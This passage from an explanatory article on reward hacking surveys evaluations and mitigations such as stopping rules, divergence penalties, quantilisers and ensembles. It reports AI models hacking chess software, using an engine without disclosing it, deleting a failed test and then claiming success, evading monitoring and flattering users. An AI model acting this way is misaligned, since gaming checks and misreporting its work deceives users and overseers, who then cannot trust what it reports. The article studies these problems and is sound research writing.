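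The figures from METR, AISI and Gray Swan can't be read as a trend, because the three organisations used different tasks and counted different things as cheating. Even within METR's results, o3's cheating rate ranged from 0.7% to 30% across two sets of tasks. Comparisons within Gray Swan's test are safer. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

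### A chess engine and "your own ability"

A model that rarely breaks an apparent rule on average can still break it every time in a particular setting. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

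In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a chess test on GPT-6 Astra. According to the prompt, the test would measure "your ability to play chess" against the best algorithms. Only a win scored a point. Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

Hoang then wondered what "your ability" includes for a model trained to use tools. He added a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it at the start of each of five runs, never used the engine and lost every game.

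Five runs alone are compatible with a true rate of engine use as high as about 45%. Hoang also looked for shorter wordings, trying 41 versions three times each and then giving the five most promising ones ten new runs each. The optimiser's curse does not affect the results of these new runs, because he did not use them to choose the five versions.

| Change to the original prompt | Runs that used the engine |
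|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 |
| Full definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The scoring rule was the same in every version, and playing without the engine meant losing, so an agent that cared only about the score would have used the engine each time. Astra gave up the point once the instruction was clear, so its behaviour in the original test does not show that it would do anything to win. Hoang argues that evaluators should distinguish between failing to infer an unstated rule and knowingly breaking a stated one.

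A commenter on the post, Brendan Long, replies that this offers little reassurance in practice. Hoang could try dozens of wordings to see which one worked, but someone giving an AI system a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. The results support this worry. "Your own knowledge" sounds about as restrictive as "your own reasoning", yet Astra used the engine in three of ten runs.

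### A bad reward or an ambiguous instruction

The chess test had both faults. The score gave full credit for a win with an engine, and the wording could be read as allowing one. Fixing either fault might have stopped the behaviour, but Hoang changed only the wording. A test that kept the original wording but gave no points for engine-assisted wins would show how much the score mattered.

The score in a prompt also differs from the reward in training. Astra's parameters did not change while it played, so the point for winning could influence it only as part of the instructions, whereas the training reward had already shaped those parameters. If training mostly rewarded finished tasks, whatever tools the model used, it could have taught Astra to read ambiguous instructions in the way that made success easiest. That would explain why Astra chose the reading it did when the instructions allowed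 two. This is a guess, because Hoang had no access to the training.

Ambiguity explains much less in other cases. Nobody instructed GPT-4o to flatter people, and OpenAI's rules for its models discourage it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether a solution that exploited the scoring code matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. A model that can identify the intended task and still does something else has not simply misunderstood. The deleted file in Gray Swan's scenario is closer to the chess case. The instruction to "free up space" did not mention other teams, although most people would assume that those teams should not lose their work.

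The measured rate of cheating depends partly on how evaluators classify ambiguous cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, reduces the ambiguity by planting loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. However, agents may also find loopholes that the evaluator did not think of.

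### What reported cases leave out

OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o did not measure flattery, so nobody can plot V against the amount of training on user feedback. The update may have been better than the old version in some respects and worse in others. OpenAI judged it worse overall, which is good evidence that something went wrong but does not show when V peaked or how far it fell.

Observers also usually cannot vary the optimisation pressure. A released model results from one amount of training on one mixture of rewards, so it supplies a single point on a curve. Gao and colleagues could fit formulas for overoptimisation only because they had many points. A single bad result could come from too much optimisation, a reward that was wrong from the start or a failure unrelated to the reward.

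Public reports of misbehaviour are also not a random sample. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that people posted online. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them, or 6%, as reward hacking. The 6% is a share of complaints, not of all uses of AI, and the site describes its entries as reports rather than verified events. People are more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones. They also cannot report failures they never noticed, so the collection probably misses the most successful cheating.

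Sampling ordinary use gives a better estimate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert, noted this in its reasoning, and then announced that the tests were converted.

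These sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own use, so they may not be typical. An agent might exaggerate because training rewarded confident reports, because it learned from people who exaggerate, or because it lost track of what it had done, and a transcript alone is not enough to tell which.

### Whether falling rates contradict the theory

Wang and colleagues present their theory as an explanation of why reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter". If that claim is meant to describe successive commercial models, it does not fit Gray Swan's results, in which some of the most capable models cheated least. AISI's figures also show no simple increase. According to 茄子, AISI thinks that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its capabilities.

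The theory and experiments support a narrower claim, which applies only when the proxy stays fixed. Pan and colleagues kept each flawed proxy fixed when they trained larger networks. Between one commercial model and the next, however, developers also repair their rewards, remove exploitable environments and add training against cheating. A fall in the rate of cheating can therefore mean that the proxy improved faster than the optimiser did. It would contradict the narrower claim only if the rewards had stayed the same.

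The Reward Hacking Benchmark, released in May 2026, provides a more controlled comparison. It tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the same multi-step tasks involving tools. According to the technology company Noqta, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks about 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9% of the time. Both started from the same base model, but R1-Zero learned almost entirely by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This supports the view that stronger optimisation of a checkable reward encourages cheating, though the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because V3 had also learned from example answers.

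Greater capability can also lower the measured rate of cheating without making a model more honest. Suppose a model never cheats on tasks it can solve fairly and cheats on half of those it cannot. If it can solve 60% of a test fairly, it cheats in 20% of runs. Once it can solve 98% fairly, it cheats in 1% of runs, although it still cheats on half of the tasks it cannot solve fairly.

Tasks with no fair solution avoid this confusion. Palisade's chess games were effectively such tasks for o3. AISI came across another example by accident, when a faulty set-up made a task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

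Better behaviour in tests may not carry over fully to real work, especially if a model can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. But Astra used an undisclosed engine in all of Hoang's original games. The two results are compatible because an average over many tasks gives little information about any one task.

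The falling rates are real progress on the behaviour Gray Swan measured, and they are evidence against the idea that cheating must grow with capability whatever developers do. They do not establish that total harm is falling. If the rate fell by four-fifths while people gave agents ten times as many tasks, the number of cheating runs would double. A more capable agent with wider access could also do more damage per run.

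## Ways to limit the damage, and how they fared in tests

Developers can repair a flaw in a reward once they find it. Other remedies aim to limit the harm from flaws nobody has found yet. A developer can optimise less, keep the policy close to behaviour people already trust, change how an agent chooses among its options, or rely less on a single proxy. All of these need some information about the true objective, V, or about which behaviour is safe, and most sacrifice some performance.

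### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The simplest way to reduce optimisation pressure is to search less, which often sacrifices little value. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on pessimistic forms of best-of-n sampling, analyses candidates whose true values, V, are normally distributed. Even someone who could see V would gain at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations on average by choosing the best of n candidates. This limit is 3.7 for 1,000 candidates and 5.3 for a million, so searching a thousand times as many raises it by only 41%. However, the formula does not determine how large n can safely be when the proxy, U, is flawed.

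For reinforcement learning, Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their picture of policies as points and rewards as directions. The developer must know an upper limit, θ, on the angle between U and V. If the policy takes a step at an angle φ to U, the angle between the step and V could be as large as φ + θ. The step might therefore lower V if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ. Since cos φ is the step's gain in U as a share of the fastest possible gain, training should stop as soon as

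gain in U per unit of distance < sin θ × fastest possible gain per unit of distance

The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.

In the earlier triangle example, the rule helps when the angle is 60 degrees but stops training too early when it is 20 degrees. At 60 degrees, the rate of gain drops from 1 to 0.55 at the sloping side. This is below sin 60°, or 0.87, so the rule stops training with V at 0.54 and prevents the fall to zero. At 20 degrees, the rate drops to 0.11, which is below sin 20°, or 0.34, so the rule stops training with V at 0.85, although V would have risen to 1 if training had continued.

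The rule can fail completely if the developer underestimates the angle. Suppose the true angle is 60 degrees and the developer believes it is at most 30. The threshold is then 0.5, and because the rate of 0.55 is above it, training continues until V is zero.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same simulated environments in which V had dropped from its peak in 19.3% of cases. With the rule, V never dropped, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The researchers could calculate the angle because they had created both rewards, but a developer would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge some of the agent's behaviour. Measuring the distance between policies also takes a lot of computation in large environments. The researchers recommend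 the method mainly for cases where V must not fall.

### Penalising distance from the starting policy

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training then maximises

average U − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to keep the model's answers similar to those on which the reward model learned, where its errors should be small.

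The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(U/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose β is 1, ordinary answers score 0, and one answer in a million contains an exploit. The trained policy uses the exploit about 2% of the time if it scores 10, and 99.8% of the time if it scores 20. The penalty therefore works well against rare exploits with moderate scores, but the policy can still come to favor an exploit, however rare, if its score is high enough.

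Kwa and colleagues prove that the problem is worse when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. If the average score under the starting policy is finite, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. To construct one, they choose a very high score, t, and raise the share of answers scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant.

Suppose, as in the earlier lesson-plan example, that the proxy's error has a 1/x² chance of being at least x. Each policy in the table raises the average proxy score by about 20.

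| Size of error, t | Share of answers with a larger error at the start | Share after the change | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 |

In the last row, all but one answer in a million are like those of the starting policy, so the average V hardly changes if V itself is light-tailed. A developer who saw a large gain in U and almost no divergence might conclude that training had gone very well.

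The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β would more likely move the policy far from its starting point, with an uncertain effect on V. They expect trouble mainly when developers keep adjusting β to hold the divergence at a set level. The policy could then raise U by making its rare exploits more extreme, while the quality of its other answers declined. Capping each answer's score would remove the heavy tail, but capping the average score would not help, because a policy could reach that cap with almost no divergence.

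The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly showed light tails. The best text their search found scored only 1.9 points above a chatbot's average, and the chatbot had about a one in 10^582 chance of writing it. If the chatbot used that text in 1% of its answers, this would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise its average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence with about 1.7 million candidates, and would raise the average score far more.

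There was no sign in these tests that the catastrophic case affects current reward models, but they covered only two fairly small models. They also do not show that a KL penalty is enough, because light-tailed errors that depend on V can still cause overshoot, as probably happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

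### Penalising the situations a policy reaches

For an agent that acts over many steps, the usual penalty compares the two policies' actions in each situation, but small differences can add up. Suppose a driving policy has a 0.01% chance at each step of leaving the road permanently, and training raises this to 1%. The divergence is only about 0.04 nats per step, but the chance of leaving the road within 500 steps rises from 5% to 99%.

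In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan instead penalise changes in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ². This is the average, over the trained policy's behaviour, of

(frequency under the trained policy / frequency under the base policy) − 1

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly. When a behaviour becomes 1,000 times as common, the logarithm is only 6.9. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero from row to row, while χ² stays at about 100. χ² would also fail with an even heavier tail, such as 1/x^1.5.

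The method comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between U and V in the situations that the base policy encounters, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × [gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a gain of 0.9 in U guarantees a gain of at least 0.375 in V, but a gain of 0.5 in U does not guarantee any gain in V, because the right-hand side is then negative.

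V is certain to rise if the gain in U is more than √(1 − r²) times √χ². This has the same form as the early-stopping rule, with r in place of cos θ and √χ² in place of the distance between policies. Because r depends only on ordinary behaviour, a designer can estimate it from familiar situations, which was impossible for the angle. However, moving into unfamiliar situations sharply increases χ², and with it the gain in U that the guarantee requires. The guarantee does not cover situations the base policy never reaches.

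The table gives the median true reward from five training runs in each environment. Higher is better, even when the numbers are negative. Traffic and diabetes results are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Training on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
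| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy always produced a policy worse than the base policy. With the occupancy penalty, the trained policies beat the base policy in all five environments. The improvement was about 85% of that available from training on V in traffic and diabetes, but only 11% in the epidemic simulator.

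The diabetes result shows the weakness of penalising differences from the base policy's actions. In this version of the simulator, the proxy counts costs and V measures the patient's health. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

For a language model that writes a single reply, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so the row for that model compares only χ² with KL. The difference of 0.13 is small, and the KL results varied by more than that between runs. Action and occupancy penalties should differ more for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

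Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the method trains a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and estimates χ² from its output. The table's results are somewhat optimistic for every penalty, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at V, which a developer could not do. However, the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths than the action penalties.

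### Choosing a good option instead of the best one

A different approach changes how an agent chooses actions. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantiliser as a safer alternative to an agent that maximises a score. She illustrated the danger of maximising with an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions of human traders. It ranks them by U and picks at random from the top fraction, q (the top 10% if q = 0.1).

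This rule makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If no action can do negative harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its original level. For instance, if the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the expected harm is at most 0.1, and it reaches this limit if all the harmful actions are in the top 1%. If harm means the chance of a disaster, the limit is a 10% chance, which might still be unacceptable.

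A smaller q raises the average proxy score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose the proxy scores of actions in the trusted distribution are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that U is never below an action's true value but exceeds it by 0.01 on average.

| Fraction, q | Average U | Largest possible average overrating | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
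| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 3% | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is strongest near q = 3%. Below that, each extra bit of selection could cost more than it gains.

A quantiliser protects against rare exploits better than a limit on KL divergence does. With q = 0.01, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000, even though it diverges from the trusted distribution by 4.6 nats. A policy with a KL limit could raise the probability of the same action to one in 100 with a divergence of only 0.08 nats (see the heavy-tail table).

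*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely to be good, even if nobody has checked any of them. But the paper raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour is one candidate, though it offers little guidance for tasks that people cannot do.

The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices. If each of ten choices has at most a 10% chance of disaster, the limit on the combined chance is 100%, which is no guarantee. An agent could avoid this by choosing among whole plans, but it would then need a trusted distribution of plans.

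*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the direction of the proxy's errors also matters. Quantilisers have the best guarantee when there is a limit on how far U can underrate an action. If only overrating is limited, either imitating the trusted behaviour or fully maximising U has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

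Carey then tested quantilisers on three tasks with human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. The quantilisers learned to copy only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximiser did | Quantilisers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
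| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilisers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. However, a developer who has the demonstrations could imitate them instead, so imitation is the more important comparison, and only one quantiliser clearly beat it. Video Pinball was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain the weak results against imitation. At q = 0.01, a quantiliser learns from about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

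Quantilisers still rank actions by a proxy function. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* proposes avoiding such functions, because there may be none that an extremely capable agent could safely maximise. An aspiration-based agent tries to reach a set target instead of getting as much of something as possible.

The earlier offset model shows why a target alone isn't enough. In that model, U was highest at twelve hours of exam practice a week and V at ten. A school aiming for a score of 96 on U could reach it with ten hours, where V is 100, or with fourteen, where V is only 84. The agent needs another safety criterion to choose between them. An agent might also take drastic measures to make certain of reaching even a modest target.

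### Newer labels and more reward models

Developers can also improve the proxy during training by having people label some of the new answers that optimisation produces, then using those labels to correct the errors in the proxy that the policy is currently exploiting. This is like re-centring a slide before raising a microscope's magnification.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about V. In the triangle, the rule would pause training at the sloping side while people compared policies a little further along it. They would find V still rising if the angle were 20 degrees, so training could continue to the optimum, but falling if it were 60 degrees, so training could stop. This check would avoid the fall in V at 60 degrees without giving up the last 0.15 of V at 20 degrees.

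Collecting new labels takes time and money, and the labels help only if people judge the new answers correctly. OpenAI believes that the fresh user feedback used in the GPT-4o update contributed to the model's flattery.

Another option is to combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble, so that an error in only one of them has less influence. In the earlier example with normal errors, where V and the error both had a variance of 1, the highest scorer of 1,000 candidates had an average V of 2.29, compared with 3.24 when choosing by V itself. Averaging five reward models with unrelated errors would raise the 2.29 to 2.96. However, models that learn from the same human judgements are likely to share many errors. If the five models shared half of the error variance, the figure would be only 2.56, and adding more models could not raise it above 2.65.

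Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested an ensemble of reward models and the occupancy penalty on a language model. The proxy reward came from a model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward, V, came from one with 8 billion. Training raised the true reward from 15.97 to 16.12 with the ensemble and to 16.51 with the occupancy penalty. The ensemble method came from a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose subtitle states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". A variant that needs less computation averages the parameters of several reward models into one.

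Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the proxy reward but has the agent treat it only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer writes a reward for mathematics scores while thinking only of schools that already teach plenty of music. The reward is then weak evidence about the value of music, because the designer had no reason to mention it. The agent would be unsure whether cutting music was acceptable, and could avoid doing so. The method depends on knowing which situations the designer considered, and on the agent being cautious when it is unsure.

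### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues also propose a cautious method that doesn't require guessing the designer's intentions. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under a reference policy, which plays the same role as the base policy above. They then solve a max-min problem by looking for the policy whose lowest score under any of these rewards is as high as possible.

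The opponent's best choice has an exact formula. If u is the gain in U, measured in standard deviations, then

worst-case gain in V = r × u − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − u²)

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and u = 0.9, this guarantees a gain of 0.46, compared with 0.375 from the formula in *Correlated Proxies*. Both formulas become positive at the same point, so they identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference policy, but they rank those policies differently.

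The table compares the two methods. The worst-case gains are in standard deviations and leave out situations that the reference policy never reaches.

| Environment | V, reference policy | V, occupancy penalty | V, max-min | Worst-case gain, occupancy penalty | Worst-case gain, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
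| Diabetes (V in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policies beat the reference policy on V in all five environments. The occupancy penalty did better in three of the five, but its results depended on choosing the setting with the highest V. Liu and colleagues chose their settings by worst-case performance, which a developer could calculate.

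The max-min method gives much better worst-case gains because it optimises for them, but they are all negative. The reference policy's worst-case gain is zero by definition, so a developer who cared only about the worst case should have kept the reference policy. Every max-min policy did improve on V, but the theorem does not guarantee an improvement for any policy in the table.

Narrowing the set of possible rewards can make the guaranteed gain positive. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The traffic and epidemic policies trained this way had worst-case gains of 0.20 and 0.65 when the possible rewards used the same features as the proxy. The gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the possible rewards used the features of the real V, which included commute time and political cost.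 The guarantee therefore disappeared when the proxy left out features that mattered, which is a common flaw in proxies.

The weights the imaginary opponent chooses also show a designer where a policy is vulnerable. In the traffic simulator, the opponent put most weight on the gap between cars, which suggests this part of the reward needs the most attention.

The method's main practical weakness is its sensitivity to r. Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four environments. Only 13 of the 36 settings beat the reference policy on V.

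| Environment | Values of r that beat the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Epidemic | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0.2 to 0.6 |

No single value of r worked in all four environments. When Liu and colleagues selected r without looking at V, the resulting policy beat the reference policy each time, but they acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose r.

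They suggest estimating r from a sample of behaviour for which people have measured V. If 100 measurements gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63. That range includes 0.4, which beat the reference policy in the traffic simulator, and 0.5 and 0.6, which did worse than it.
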